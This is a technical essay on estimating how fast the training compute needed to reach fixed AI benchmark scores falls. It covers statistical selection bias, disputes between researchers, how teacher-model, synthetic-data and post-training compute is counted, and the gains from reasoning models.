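Choosing the lowest of many noisy estimates makes the required compute look lower than it is. Suppose methods never improve, so every model needs the same compute to reach the target. Suppose also that researchers' estimates of this compute are off by random factors that follow a log-normal distribution, where one standard deviation is a factor of 3. The logarithm of each estimate is then normally distributed with a standard deviation of $\ln 3 \approx 1.10$.

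The lowest of ten draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.54 standard deviations below the mean. The model with the lowest estimate therefore appears to have used too little compute by a factor of about

$$e^{1.54 \times 1.10} \approx 5.4$$

Even with no progress, the compute requirement would seem to have fallen 5.4-fold if only one model had reached the target at the start and ten had done so two years later. That is about 2.3-fold per year, or a halving time of ten months.

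The size of the effect depends on the quality of the estimates. Epoch AI's Confident grade has a 90% interval of a factor of 3, which implies a standard deviation of about a factor of 2. The Likely grade implies a standard deviation of about a factor of 4.

| Number of models | Confident estimates | Standard deviation of a factor of 3 | Likely estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.5 times too low | 1.9 times too low | 2.2 times too low |
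| 5 | 2.2 | 3.6 | 5.1 |
| 10 | 2.8 | 5.4 | 8.6 |
| 14 | 3.1 | 6.5 | 11 |
| Apparent fall per year if the pool grows from 1 to 10 in two years | 1.7-fold | 2.3-fold | 2.9-fold |

The bias grows more slowly as the pool gets larger. With a standard deviation of a factor of 3, going from 1 model to 10 multiplies the bias by 5.4, and going from 10 to 100 multiplies it by another 2.9. The bias also matters less over a long period, because a 5.4-fold error spread over seven years is 1.3-fold per year.

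Real differences in efficiency between developers have a similar effect, because a larger pool of developers is more likely to include an unusually efficient one. The resulting fall in compute is real, but it comes from more teams trying rather than from better methods.

Counting the records doesn't reveal much either. Krug, in *Records in a changing world*, reviews the mathematics of records in random sequences. Without a trend, the $n$th entry is equally likely to hold any rank among the first $n$, so it has a $1/n$ chance of being a record. The expected number of records among $n$ entries is therefore

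$$1 + \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{3} + \dots + \frac{1}{n}$$

This sum is 2.9 for ten models and only 5.2 for a hundred. *Extremes and Records* (2019) also shows this very slow growth. The capability bands that Ho and colleagues used contained 6 to 12 models each, so chance alone would produce an average of 2.5 to 3.1 records per band. Meeting their minimum of three records is therefore not evidence of progress.

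The ImageNet series has six records among 16 networks. Without a trend, a series of that length would have 3.4 records on average, and six or more about 6% of the time. The 44-fold fall in compute is better evidence of progress, because errors in counting operations are far too small to produce it.

Records can also keep coming simply because the number of attempts grows. Krug describes Yang's attempt to model why athletes break Olympic records so often. If the number of competitors grows by a factor of $a$ from one event to the next, the chance of a new record settles at $(a-1)/a$, even if athletes never get better. Yang estimated that $a$ was about 1.08 between Olympic Games, which gives a 7% chance, too low to explain the records. But if the number of new models that reach a target doubles every year, $a$ is 2, and about half of years will bring a record by luck alone.

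A more realistic model combines a steady trend with random noise, as in *Records and sequences of records from random variables with a linear trend* (2010). The chance of a new record then also settles at a constant value. In the long run, the records fall at the same rate as the trend, because selection lowers the line by a roughly constant amount without changing its slope. Most of the distortion comes early, when the series moves from a first model included regardless of its compute to later ones included because they used less, so short series are affected most.

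### How much one model can change the slope

Scher tested this by removing one record-setting model at a time, finding the records again without it, and refitting the line. The records have to be found again because removing one can make a model that had been just above it a new record. The slopes below are in orders of magnitude per year, so 1 means a 10-fold fall each year and 2 means a 100-fold fall.

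| Threshold | Records | Slope with all models | Lowest slope with one removed | Highest slope with one removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7 | 1.20 | 0.96 | 1.35 |
| 10 | 3 | 1.85 | 0.06 | 7.01 |
| 15 | 6 | 1.04 | 0.90 | 1.10 |
| 20 | 8 | 0.94 | 0.89 | 1.52 |
| 25 | 7 | 2.32 | 1.70 | 2.50 |
| 30 | 5 | 1.22 | 1.13 | 1.41 |
| 35 | 5 | 1.41 | 1.33 | 3.98 |
| 40 | 6 | 1.22 | 0.93 | 4.22 |
| 45 | 6 | 4.48 | 3.52 | 5.32 |

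At five of the nine thresholds, the slope stayed within a range of 0.8 orders of magnitude. At the threshold of 10, it ranged from a 1.2-fold fall per year to a 10-million-fold fall. The three records for that threshold in Scher's results date from March 2023, July 2023 and April 2024. Compute fell about 250-fold in the four months between the first two, but only by about a tenth in the following nine months, so the line fits only the steep drop when the last record is left out and only the nearly flat part when the first, GPT-4, is left out. Most of the 250-fold drop probably reflects how far GPT-4 exceeded this threshold.

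Scher concluded that outliers were not the main reason for the high rates, since the lowest slopes were often still steep. This is reasonable for most thresholds, because at every threshold except 10, the required compute still fell at least 7-fold per year after the most influential model was removed. But leaving out one model can't reveal a bias that affects the whole series, such as the tendency to select models whose compute is underestimated.

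Errors in the database show how strong that tendency is. In early versions of the analysis, the overall rate came out at figures such as 200-fold per year. Scher traced this to a couple of models whose compute estimates were much too low, including Alibaba's Qwen3-Omni-30B-A3B and Cohere's Aya Expanse 8B. Correcting the entries brought the rate down. An equally large overestimate would usually have had no effect, because a model whose estimate is too high sets a record only if it is the first to reach the target.

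The threshold of 45 starts with such a first model, xAI's Grok 3. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same threshold about a week later and is estimated to have used roughly a tenth of the compute. At that rate, the compute needed would fall by a factor of $10^{52}$ in a year. The two companies had built models of similar ability with very different amounts of compute; as Scher points out, nobody improved training methods that much in one week. Even without Grok 3, the slope at this threshold is 3.5 orders of magnitude per year, so the problem isn't limited to one model.

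In a similar example from Ho and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed about as well, and used around a fifth of the training compute. If compute kept falling fivefold every month, it would fall by a factor of $5^{12}$, or about 244 million, in a year. Epoch AI cites this case and Scher's 30,000-fold slope as reasons to trust the approach less and to look at the median across targets.

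A tiny difference in score can decide whether such a pair enters the data. When Scher included all compute estimates, even the Speculative ones, the series for the threshold of 50 started with Grok 4 in July 2025 and gave a fall of $2.65 \times 10^{16}$ per year. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had come out five months earlier with a score of 49.9, so another tenth of a point would have put it first in the series. Claude 3.7 Sonnet used much less compute than xAI's models, so Grok 4 would then probably not have been a record, and the absurd slope would have disappeared.

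### Shah's criticism and Scher's reply

Shah, a research scientist at Google DeepMind and a co-author of the capability-scale study, argued that two models were driving Scher's results. Grok 3 and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B were widely thought to be inefficient, using a great deal of compute to make up for weaker methods. Any series that started with one of them would show a steep fall in required compute as soon as a more efficient developer caught up. Shah expected removing both to bring the results close to those of earlier studies. Shah suggested that, if the difference mattered, it would be better to report one rate for catching up with Grok or Llama and another for catching up with GPT, Claude or Gemini.

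Shah also objected to the spread of the results. The yearly factor can't be below 1, yet the slopes ranged from 1.15-fold to 19,400-fold per year when Scher used only Confident estimates, and far higher with Grok 4 included. Shah saw this spread and the method's sensitivity to choices that shouldn't matter much as the main signs of unreliability, more than the small dataset.

Scher replied that Llama 3.1 405B set a record at only one threshold, 25, and wasn't the most influential model even there. The slopes at thresholds 30, 35 and 40 were steep without either model. Scher then reran the analysis with both models excluded.

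| Sample | Weighted mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| All models in the main analysis | 57-fold per year | 16-fold per year |
| Without Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B | 44-fold per year | 16-fold per year |

Shah accepted that the claim about the two models was wrong, but still thought that a drop from 57-fold to 44-fold was large for removing two data points. Shah suspected that nearly all of the drop came from Grok 3, and preferred the median, which didn't change.

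Some models are missing from the series because nobody has a good compute estimate for them. OpenAI's o1 reached Grok 3's level earlier and plausibly used less compute. Including it would have kept Grok 3 out of the series and made the slope less steep. Missing models can make progress look too fast or too slow, depending on when they came out. Shah expected them to make it look too slow more often, because they include some of the most efficient models.

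Scher agreed that the slopes varied too much to be confident in any particular number, but noted that most were still higher than the 3-fold yearly rate Scher had believed before. Shah agreed that 3-fold per year was too low for catch-up progress but thought Scher's figures were too high, partly because developers increasingly train models to do well on benchmarks.

Both predicted the least compute any model would use to reach 65 on the index within a year, and their forecasts turned out to be close. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, a Chinese model released on 29 September 2025, scored 65.9 with an estimated $3.8 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP.

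| Forecaster | Central estimate (FLOP) | 80% interval (FLOP) | Implied fall in one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shah | 3 × 10²³ | 6 × 10²² to 10²⁴ | 13-fold (4-fold to 63-fold) |
| Scher | 1.9 × 10²³ | 1.9 × 10²² to 1.9 × 10²⁴ | 20-fold (2-fold to 200-fold) |

The year ended in September 2026. A fair test needs scores from the late-2025 version of the index, and Scher expected its mix of benchmarks to change.

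Scher's two summaries have different practical implications. *The Closing Window*, whose range goes up to Scher's 60-fold per year, warns that governments would have to keep lowering any legal threshold based on training compute. The compute needed to reach a fixed score falls 1,000-fold in 20 months at 60-fold per year, 30 months at 16-fold, and more than six years at 3-fold.

### Remedies and their costs

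The simplest remedy is to require a minimum time span. If the ratio between two compute estimates is wrong by a factor of 2, the yearly rate is wrong by a factor of 4,096 when the models are a month apart, 2 when they are a year apart, and 1.3 when they are three years apart. Requiring at least a year would remove the 30,000-fold slope and leave Scher's thresholds of 5, 10, 15 and 20, with a median of 13-fold per year. It would also remove every target harder than GPT-4's score. The four remaining series all start with GPT-4, so an error in its compute estimate would affect all of them.

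Leave-one-out tests are easy to run and show when a slope depends on a single model. They don't show which slope is right, and they can miss an error that a whole family of models shares, because when one member is removed, another may take its place as the record-setter.

A bootstrap goes further by drawing many random samples from the data, with replacement, and repeating the whole analysis on each. The samples must come from all the models that reached the target, not only the records, so that other models can become records. Each model is absent from about 37% of the samples, so the spread of the slopes reflects the influence of several models at once. However, bootstrapping works poorly for minima, because a sample can omit the model with the lowest compute but can never include one with even lower compute that is missing from the data. The resulting interval therefore covers only part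 of the uncertainty.

Researchers can also test how easily errors in the compute estimates change the list of records. They multiply each estimate by a random factor whose range depends on the estimate's confidence grade, then find the records and fit the line again. But the published estimates already contain errors, so adding more introduces the selection bias a second time. Correcting the bias would require a statistical model of the true compute values that pulls unusually low estimates towards what similar AI models used. The result would then depend on the statistical model's assumptions.

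Taking the median across targets limits the effect of one extreme slope, but it helps less when several targets share the same outlier. With all compute estimates included, Scher's median rose to 70-fold per year because four more thresholds had extreme slopes. All four series started on Grok 4's release date. Without those thresholds, the median would have been 17-fold.

Another option is to pool the data by fitting parallel lines, with one slope for all targets and a separate height for each:

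$$\log C_{s,i} = a_s - b\,t_{s,i}$$

Here $s$ is the target and $i$ is the record-setting model. Each series then has weight proportional to its own $\sum (t_i - \bar t)^2$, so a series that lasts four times as long has about 16 times the weight. The threshold of 45 would have only about 1% of the total weight in Scher's data. If the records in each series were evenly spaced, the pooled rate would be about 16-fold per year, the same as the median.

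Pooling assumes that the compute needed falls equally fast at every threshold, which may be false. It also gives a misleadingly narrow interval unless the calculation allows for the same model appearing in several series. The longest series, for thresholds of 5, 15 and 20, would have about 84% of the weight, and all three start with GPT-4. Again assuming even spacing, a threefold error in GPT-4's compute would change the pooled rate to about 12-fold or 22-fold per year, depending on the direction of the error.

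## Compute spent on teacher models, pretraining and external data

Even a well-fitted halving time depends on what the compute figures include. Many recent models learned partly from the outputs of larger models, and the published figure for a small model usually leaves out what the large one cost. Researchers therefore need a counting boundary, a rule for which computation they charge to a model. Three rules cover most of the choices:

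- Final run only: count the run that produced the model, and nothing else.
- Full charge: add the whole training compute of every upstream model (any model whose outputs or parameters the training used), plus the cost of producing those outputs.
- Shared charge: divide each upstream model's training compute among all its uses, and add one share.

Suppose a teacher with 200 billion parameters took $10^{25}$ FLOP to train and was the first model to reach the target score. Two years later, a student with 5 billion parameters reaches the same score after a run of $10^{23}$ FLOP, using 100 billion tokens of text that the teacher wrote for it. Writing a token takes one forward pass, or 2 FLOP per parameter, so the text cost

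$$2 \times (2 \times 10^{11}) \times 10^{11} = 4 \times 10^{22}\text{ FLOP}.$$

| Rule | Compute charged to the student (FLOP) | Fall since the teacher | Halving time (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final run only | 1.0 × 10²³ | 100-fold | 3.6 |
| Final run and generated text | 1.4 × 10²³ | 71-fold | 3.9 |
| Shared charge, teacher has 100 uses | 2.4 × 10²³ | 42-fold | 4.5 |
| Shared charge, teacher has 10 uses | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | 9-fold | 7.7 |
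| Full charge | 1.01 × 10²⁵ | None | None |

If a student's total includes all of its teacher's training compute, the student can never use less compute than the teacher. It can still set a record against an unrelated older model that used more than the student and teacher combined.

Dividing the teacher's training compute among its uses seems fairest, but it is hard to do. If a "use" means training a student, the teacher might have ten uses, and each student's share would be a tenth. If shares depend on the number of tokens the teacher generates, and it generates 100 trillion for paying customers, the student's share is only a thousandth. The number of uses also keeps growing after the student's release, so the student's share would keep falling and the compute requirement for past dates would keep changing. Outsiders rarely know the number of uses. Most published estimates are close to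 the final-run rule. Epoch AI's compute figures include pretraining and later training stages but not the generation of synthetic data (text written by models), according to its *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*.

The European Commission counts some of the compute spent on teacher models when deciding whether a model exceeds its threshold of $10^{25}$ FLOP. Developers must include the compute used to generate private synthetic data, even for samples they discarded, but not the compute used to train the teacher. If the developer in the example had generated a trillion tokens and kept the best 100 billion, the counted compute would be $5 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP and the fall would be 20-fold. The Commission exempts publicly accessible synthetic data because developers may be unable to tell it from other public text. Publishing the trillion tokens would therefore reduce the counted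 compute to $10^{23}$ FLOP without changing how the student was trained. In *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) look for counting rules that developers can't easily game, and this exemption looks easy to game.

### Distillation

In the original form of distillation, the student learns from the teacher's probabilities instead of from text the teacher wrote. At each position in the training text, the teacher assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the student adjusts its parameters to match. This gives the student more information than the one token that actually came next, but the teacher has to read everything the student reads. Relative to the student's own training, that costs

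$$\frac{2 N_T D}{6 N_S D} = \frac{N_T}{3 N_S},$$

where $N_T$ and $N_S$ are the two parameter counts and $D$ is the number of tokens. For the teacher and student above, the ratio is 13, so the teacher's reading would take $1.3 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, far more than the student's run. A developer can store the probabilities and reuse them for other students, which spreads the cost.

In *Distillation Scaling Laws*, Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025) tested how much it matters which compute is counted. They trained teachers and students of 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on web text and fitted an equation that predicts the student's loss. They then compared distillation with ordinary training at the same total compute, with and without counting the compute for training the teacher and for running it on text. When the total included the teacher's training and the teacher had only one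 student, ordinary training always gave the lower loss. Distillation could give a lower loss only if the teacher already existed or had other uses, and only up to a level of compute that rises with the student's size.

On this evidence, distillation saves compute by reusing a teacher that has already been trained, so the saving disappears if all of the teacher's compute is counted toward one student. However, this result is for loss on ordinary web text. A teacher that was also trained to answer questions can pass on skills that web text barely contains, so benchmark scores could improve more than loss does.

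DistilBERT is a popular example of a large compute saving, but the usual figure for that saving is wrong. In *DistilBERT, a distilled version of BERT*, Sanh, Debut and colleagues (2019) halved the number of layers in BERT, a Google language model, and trained the smaller network to imitate the original. DistilBERT scored 77.0 on GLUE, a collection of nine language tests, compared with 79.5 for its teacher, BERT-base, so it kept 97% of the score with 40% fewer parameters. Epoch AI says DistilBERT needed only 3% of BERT's training compute, and later inferred a thirty- to forty-fold saving from this.

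Sanh and colleagues trained DistilBERT on eight V100 chips for about 90 hours, or 720 chip-hours. They compared this with RoBERTa, which took 1,024 V100s for a day, and give no compute figure for BERT. DistilBERT's compute was 2.9% of RoBERTa's, which is probably the source of the 3% figure.

BERT-base, the teacher, trained for a million steps on batches of 256 passages of up to 512 tokens, so by the $6ND$ rule its training took at most $8.7 \times 10^{19}$ FLOP. At 30% utilisation, the chips that trained its student, DistilBERT, would have performed $9.7 \times 10^{19}$ FLOP with 16-bit numbers or $1.2 \times 10^{19}$ with 32-bit numbers. By this rough estimate, training the student probably took at least a seventh as much compute as training the teacher, and possibly more than training the teacher did.

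DistilBERT also scored lower than its teacher, BERT (77.0 against 79.5), so it wouldn't meet a target of 79.5. If the target were 77.0, BERT's compute should be counted only until it first reached that score, which would further shrink any compute saving.

Better figures are available for a more recent case, in which DeepSeek used its reasoning model R1 to train smaller students built on Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives the scores below on MATH (competition problems) and GPQA (hard science questions), and puts R1's training compute at $4 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP. The students' compute is calculated with the $6ND$ rule, where $D$ is the 18 trillion tokens Alibaba used for Qwen2.5.

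| Model | MATH | GPQA | Student's pretraining (FLOP) | With a full charge for R1 (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3% | 71.5% | – | 4.0 × 10²⁴ |
| 32-billion-parameter student | 94.3% | 62.1% | 3.5 × 10²⁴ | 7.5 × 10²⁴ |
| 14-billion-parameter student | 93.9% | 59.1% | 1.5 × 10²⁴ | 5.5 × 10²⁴ |
| 7-billion-parameter student | 92.8% | 49.1% | 7.6 × 10²³ | 4.8 × 10²⁴ |
| 1.5-billion-parameter student | 83.9% | 33.8% | 1.6 × 10²³ | 4.2 × 10²⁴ |

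Distilling R1 can take as few as 4 billion tokens. Generating those tokens and training the 7-billion-parameter student on them would add less than 0.1% to the student's pretraining compute. Nearly all of the difference between the last two columns is therefore the compute used to train R1 itself.

The saving also depends on the target. The 7-billion-parameter student reached 90% on MATH with a fifth of R1's compute, while the only student to reach 60% on GPQA used almost as much as R1. Epoch AI found a similar contrast when it compared these students with ordinary models. Distillation reduced the pretraining compute needed several-fold on GPQA and by multiple orders of magnitude on MATH. Epoch AI guesses that the saving is several-fold for a broad range of abilities, and would be surprised if a model a hundred times smaller than its teacher kept them all.

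### Pretraining on other data

A literal reading of "final run only" can exclude most of a model's own training. For the 7-billion-parameter student, the last stage trained on 4 billion tokens of R1's text and took about $1.7 \times 10^{20}$ FLOP, roughly 1/4,500 of the compute used for its pretraining. Studies of language models normally include pretraining because it sets nearly all of the parameter values that the last stage adjusts.

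The same problem could have ruined the AlexNet series. Suppose someone trains EfficientNet-b0 on 300 million other photographs, once each, and the network then matches AlexNet after seeing only a tenth of ImageNet. The ImageNet stage takes

$$3 \times 0.1 \times (0.39 \times 10^9) \times (1.28 \times 10^6) = 1.5 \times 10^{14}\text{ FLOP},$$

which is about 1,800 times less than AlexNet used and would halve the measured halving time to eight months. With the earlier stage included, the total is $3.5 \times 10^{17}$ FLOP, a third more than AlexNet.

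OpenAI's public tracker avoided this problem by allowing only ImageNet data, which left no upstream pretraining compute to count. The rule is easy to check, but it excludes any progress that comes from finding better images. It is also unclear how the rule applies to teacher models. A large network trained only on ImageNet could label the photographs for a small one, and those labels might count as forbidden "other data" or as automated augmentation, which the rule allows.

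Pretraining and distillation are hard to separate when a student model reuses its teacher's parameters. DistilBERT started from every other layer of its teacher, BERT. When Sanh and colleagues started from random values instead, the GLUE score fell by 3.7 points, more than when they removed any one part of the training objective. The Commission counts the training behind any existing parameters a model starts from toward that model's compute, but exempts the training of a teacher used for distillation. These two provisions conflict for a student that starts from its teacher's parameters.

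Counting this compute could change at least one published result, the 50-fold fall in the compute needed to reach a fixed score on MMLU-Pro. The low-compute end of that fall is Nvidia's Minitron 4B, which also began as part of a larger model. If training the larger model took more than $1.3 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP, roughly the compute needed to train a 7-billion-parameter model on 3 trillion tokens, counting all of it would eliminate the fall.

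### Generated and filtered text

Microsoft's Phi models are small language models whose training data includes a large share of synthetic text. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote much of this text for phi-4, and Epoch AI estimates that generating it took about 25% as much compute as phi-4's pretraining. Adding 25% to the newer model's compute would turn a 10-fold fall over one year into an 8-fold fall, and a halving time of 3.6 months into 4.0. Epoch AI considers phi-4 a relatively extreme case, so for most models the compute spent on generating data should make little difference. Training GPT-4o took far more compute than generating the text. If all of that training were counted toward phi-4, phi-4's total would exceed GPT-4o's, so it couldn't lower the compute needed to reach any score that GPT-4o had already reached.

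Developers also use models to filter text, by scoring web pages and keeping the best. If a filter with $F$ parameters keeps a fraction $r$ of what it reads, and a model with $N$ parameters then trains once on what is left, the filtering costs

$$\frac{2F \times D/r}{6ND} = \frac{F}{3Nr}$$

as much as the training. For the 5-billion-parameter student and a filter that keeps a tenth of the text, this is 7% with a filter of 100 million parameters and 67% with one of a billion. The $6ND$ rule omits this cost. Many developers download the same filtered collections, though, so each one's share may be tiny.

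### Whether to include distilled models

Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their main estimate because they wanted to know how a model's capability depends on the compute used in its final training run. A distilled model's capability also depends on its teacher's compute, so counting only the final run would make its training look more efficient than it was. Heavy use of synthetic data causes the same problem.

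Scher included models trained with help from existing models, and considers excluding them unprincipled when the aim is to measure catch-up progress. Developers will by default use existing models to write training data, supply probabilities and even help with the research, so an estimate that ignores this help doesn't reflect latecomers' situation.

Neither side denies that the teacher's compute contributes to the student; they disagree because they are measuring different things. Scher's choice is right for measuring the least compute a newcomer must spend today. Ho and colleagues have the better argument for measuring how much training methods have improved, or how much compute a capability would take if no one had reached it before, because a student depends on someone having already trained the teacher.

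Scher's argument also depends on newcomers having access to a teacher model. Scher acknowledges that they sometimes don't and mentions reports that Anthropic cut off OpenAI employees' access to its Claude models. If leading companies kept their best models private, catching up would take more compute than the final-run figures suggest.

So far the choice has hardly affected the main estimate. When Ho and colleagues put the distilled models back in, the estimated fall in required compute went from about 6-fold per year to about 5-fold. (The rounded inputs they give for the second version, a yearly gain of 0.3 and a slope of 0.1625, imply about 6-fold again.) When they followed the most efficient models instead of the most capable, the estimate rose from 8-fold to 9-fold with the slope from the first Llama family and did not change with the slopes from the other two.

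This is weaker evidence than it seems that distillation contributes little, because companies often don't disclose whether they distilled a model. Ho and colleagues suspect that OpenAI may have partly distilled even o3, one of the best models of its time, from GPT-4.5. They also think that many recent models trained on synthetic data, in undisclosed amounts. Both versions of the estimate therefore probably include models that learned from other models, so comparing the two versions can't show what the rate would be without such models.

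Distillation seems to be common, both within companies and between them. Meta distilled its smaller Llama 4 models from the larger Behemoth, and Epoch AI describes distillation as increasingly standard among leading developers. Anthropic has accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on Claude's outputs. Epoch AI reports that MiniMax may have obtained as many as 100 billion tokens, the amount in the worked example and about 25 times what it can take to distill R1. These are individual cases and one company's accusation, and no one seems to have measured what share of new models were trained with a teacher model.

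### Better data or better algorithms

Distillation and filtering are two ways training data has improved, and some researchers think better data explains most of the measured fall in compute. Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, points out that Alibaba's Qwen3 has nearly the same architecture and training setup as Meta's older Llama 2 but performs far better. Llama 2 was trained mostly on ordinary web pages, while Qwen3's training data also included huge amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions. Millidge says the argument is based on experience in the field, not detailed evidence, and proposes testing it by training old and new model designs on old and new data, with the same compute, to see which change helps more.

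*Pretraining progress is mostly data*, a 2026 experiment, does roughly this. It combines model recipes from 2019 to 2025 with public text collections from the same period, in training runs of up to $10^{19}$ FLOP, and scores the resulting models on ten fairly easy tests.

| Change from 2019 to 2025 | Total fall in compute | Fall per year | Halving time (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newer data only | 12-fold | 1.51-fold | 20 |
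| Newer model recipe only | 3.7-fold | 1.24-fold | 38 |
| Both | About 15-fold | 1.57-fold | 18 |

If the two savings were independent, they would multiply to 44-fold, but the combined saving is only about a third of that. The share attributed to data therefore depends on which change is made first. Changing the data first saves 12-fold, and the newer recipe then adds a factor of 1.25. Changing the recipe first saves 3.7-fold, and the newer data then adds a factor of 4. Data contributes more in either order, but only slightly more when the recipe changes first.

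The result may not carry over to large models. Small models have little capacity, so they benefit more from careful data selection, while a large model might do better with more text of lower average quality. The experiment also leaves out synthetic data, so it could understate the importance of data. The choice of tests affects which data counts as better. The Pile, a varied collection that includes patents, court opinions and computer code, did worse than the older OpenWebText, probably because the tests mostly consist of questions in ordinary English. The compute count follows the $6ND$ rule, so it excludes the compute used to filter the newest collection.

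Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, guesses at a similar split. Nanochat, Karpathy's small open-source training program, matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests for $73, about 600 times less than GPT-2 cost to train seven years earlier. Byrnes suggests that this could be 6-fold from cheaper hardware, 2.5-fold from running the hardware better, 5-fold from better learning algorithms and 8-fold from better data. Only the last two reduce the number of operations. Together they reduce it 40-fold, which is a halving every 16 months, and better data accounts for slightly more than half of the halvings. Byrnes has no experience of training language models and didn't check the split in detail, so his estimate shows only that such a split is plausible.

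The rival explanation is scale dependence. MIT FutureTech's *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, a summary of the experiments with LSTMs and Transformers, attributes most of the past decade's gains in pretraining efficiency to innovations that save more compute as models grow. Those experiments can't rule out a large role for data, because they kept the training text the same and measured loss, whereas better data mostly raises benchmark scores. Epoch AI thinks both explanations are partly right. It notes that models improved over the past year without much growth in training compute, and better data explains this more easily than scale-dependent innovations do. It also doubts that data accounts for all of the progress, since some studies try to exclude distilled models and synthetic data and still find very fast progress. Incomplete disclosure could explain part of that finding,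 because researchers can exclude only the models they know were trained in these ways.

Some of the better data is written by people. Millidge puts the revenue of Scale AI and Surge AI, which supply AI companies with human-made training data, at around $1 billion each, and says that leading laboratories pay doctors and other specialists to write questions and worked answers. This work can lower the compute needed to reach a score, but it takes almost no FLOP, so counting all the compute used by upstream models would still leave it out.

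## Post-training and compute used at test time

After pretraining, a language model only continues text, so it may follow a question with more questions. Post-training trains it to answer. In instruction tuning, developers train the model on example requests paired with good responses. In reinforcement learning, the model writes several attempts, a rule or a second model grades them, and training makes the high-scoring attempts more likely. The grades can reflect human preferences or, in mathematics and programming, an automatic check of the answer.

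Since late 2024, developers have also used reinforcement learning to train reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, which write out many intermediate steps before answering. Test-time compute is the compute a model uses to produce its answers.

Post-training and test-time compute can both distort estimates of the training compute needed to reach a benchmark score. Published compute figures mostly cover pretraining, so they often leave out post-training. When a model reaches the score by writing longer answers, the improvement appears as a reduction in the training compute needed.

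### Counting reinforcement learning

Wilhelm (2026), in *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?*, divides the compute used in reinforcement learning into three parts: writing the attempts, updating the model and grading. Suppose a model with $N$ parameters writes $R$ tokens of attempts and then trains on all of them. Writing takes $2NR$ FLOP and training takes $6NR$. If an automatic check does the grading at almost no cost, the total relative to pretraining on $D$ tokens is

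$$\frac{8NR}{6ND} = \frac{4R}{3D}$$

Post-training would use 10% as much compute as pretraining on 15 trillion tokens if the model wrote about 1.1 trillion tokens, or 110 million attempts of 10,000 tokens each. This assumes 8 FLOP per parameter for each token, 2 to generate it and 6 to train on it. A grading model of the same size that reads every attempt would raise the total to 10.

Outsiders usually can't do this calculation, because developers rarely publish $R$. Epoch AI finds too little public data to work out how fast post-training compute has grown. Its best guess is that the compute needed falls 10-fold each year. That figure is meant to include all training compute, so it rests on judgement rather than measurement. Wilhelm wants papers to report the total FLOP and how it divides among the parts.

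### The share of post-training

Post-training used to take up a tiny share of training compute. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives 5,000 chip-hours for post-training out of 2.788 million, or 0.2%, though the model also learned from the outputs of DeepSeek's R1 models. Before reasoning models, developers usually spent about 100 times as much compute on pretraining as on post-training, according to an Epoch AI article on why GPT-5 took less compute to train than GPT-4.5. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the report on DeepSeek-V3's successor, gives a post-training budget of more than 10% of the pretraining cost.

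Scher's analysis for MIRI mostly counts only pretraining compute. Scher judged that post-training took less than 10% as much compute as pretraining for the vast majority of models in the sample, and named Grok 4 as an exception. Palazzolo's *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning* reports that xAI said it used 10 times as much compute on reinforcement learning for Grok 4 as for Grok 3. Epoch AI's *Grok 4 training resources* estimates a total of 246 million H100-hours for Grok 4, but this figure is uncertain because it relies largely on public statements by xAI that Epoch describes as often vague. Scher's main result excludes Grok 4, so this exception doesn't affect it.

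Leaving out post-training causes a larger error for some 2026 models. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* reports that 85% of the compute for this programming model went into additional training and reinforcement learning on top of Kimi K2.5, an open model from Moonshot. The 85% includes further pretraining, so the share for reinforcement learning alone is lower. Counting only the compute behind Kimi K2.5 would still understate Composer 2.5's total by a factor of almost seven.

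A small experiment suggests that the best share of compute to use for reinforcement learning grows with total compute. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) fixes total compute, stops pretraining at different points and uses the rest for reinforcement learning. For a model with 20 million parameters, the best share rose from 5% to 32% as total compute increased. The percentages may be quite different for large models.

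The effect on a halving time depends on how much the share changes between the two models. Suppose pretraining compute falls 10-fold in a year and the older model's post-training used 1% as much compute as its pretraining.

| Newer model's post-training, relative to its pretraining | Fall in total training compute | Halving time (months) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10-fold | 3.6 |
| 10% | 9.2-fold | 3.8 |
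| 100% | 5-fold | 5.1 |
| 570% (85% of the total) | 1.5-fold | 20 |

If Scher's judgement is right, leaving out post-training barely matters for models up to 2025. It would matter a great deal for a series that ended with a model like Composer 2.5.

A training stage's share of chip time can also differ from its share of operations. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes 15% to 35% utilisation for pretraining. It assumes less for reinforcement learning, 5% to 20% in the main text and 1% to 10% in the appendix, because generating text uses chips less fully than training does. At the geometric middle of each range, pretraining performs 2.3 or 7 times as many operations per hour of chip time as reinforcement learning, respectively. If DeepSeek's 10% refers to chip time, it could therefore be only 4% or 1.4% of the operations.

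### How much reasoning models gained

In Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, Ho and Berg (2025) estimated how much more pretraining compute OpenAI's GPT-4o would have needed to match o1. They fitted an S-shaped curve relating score to pretraining compute for OpenAI's GPT models, found the compute at which the curve reaches o1's score, and divided it by GPT-4o's compute. They estimated that GPT-4o would have needed about 9 times as much pretraining compute to match o1's GPQA score at its high reasoning setting.

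Ho and Berg repeated this on MATH and on a mock version of AIME, a school mathematics competition, and also compared Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The estimated compute savings ranged from 1-fold to 100-fold, with a central value of about 10-fold. They think the reasoning models probably used less than 20% more training compute than the models they started from, so counting this extra compute would still leave a saving of about 8-fold.

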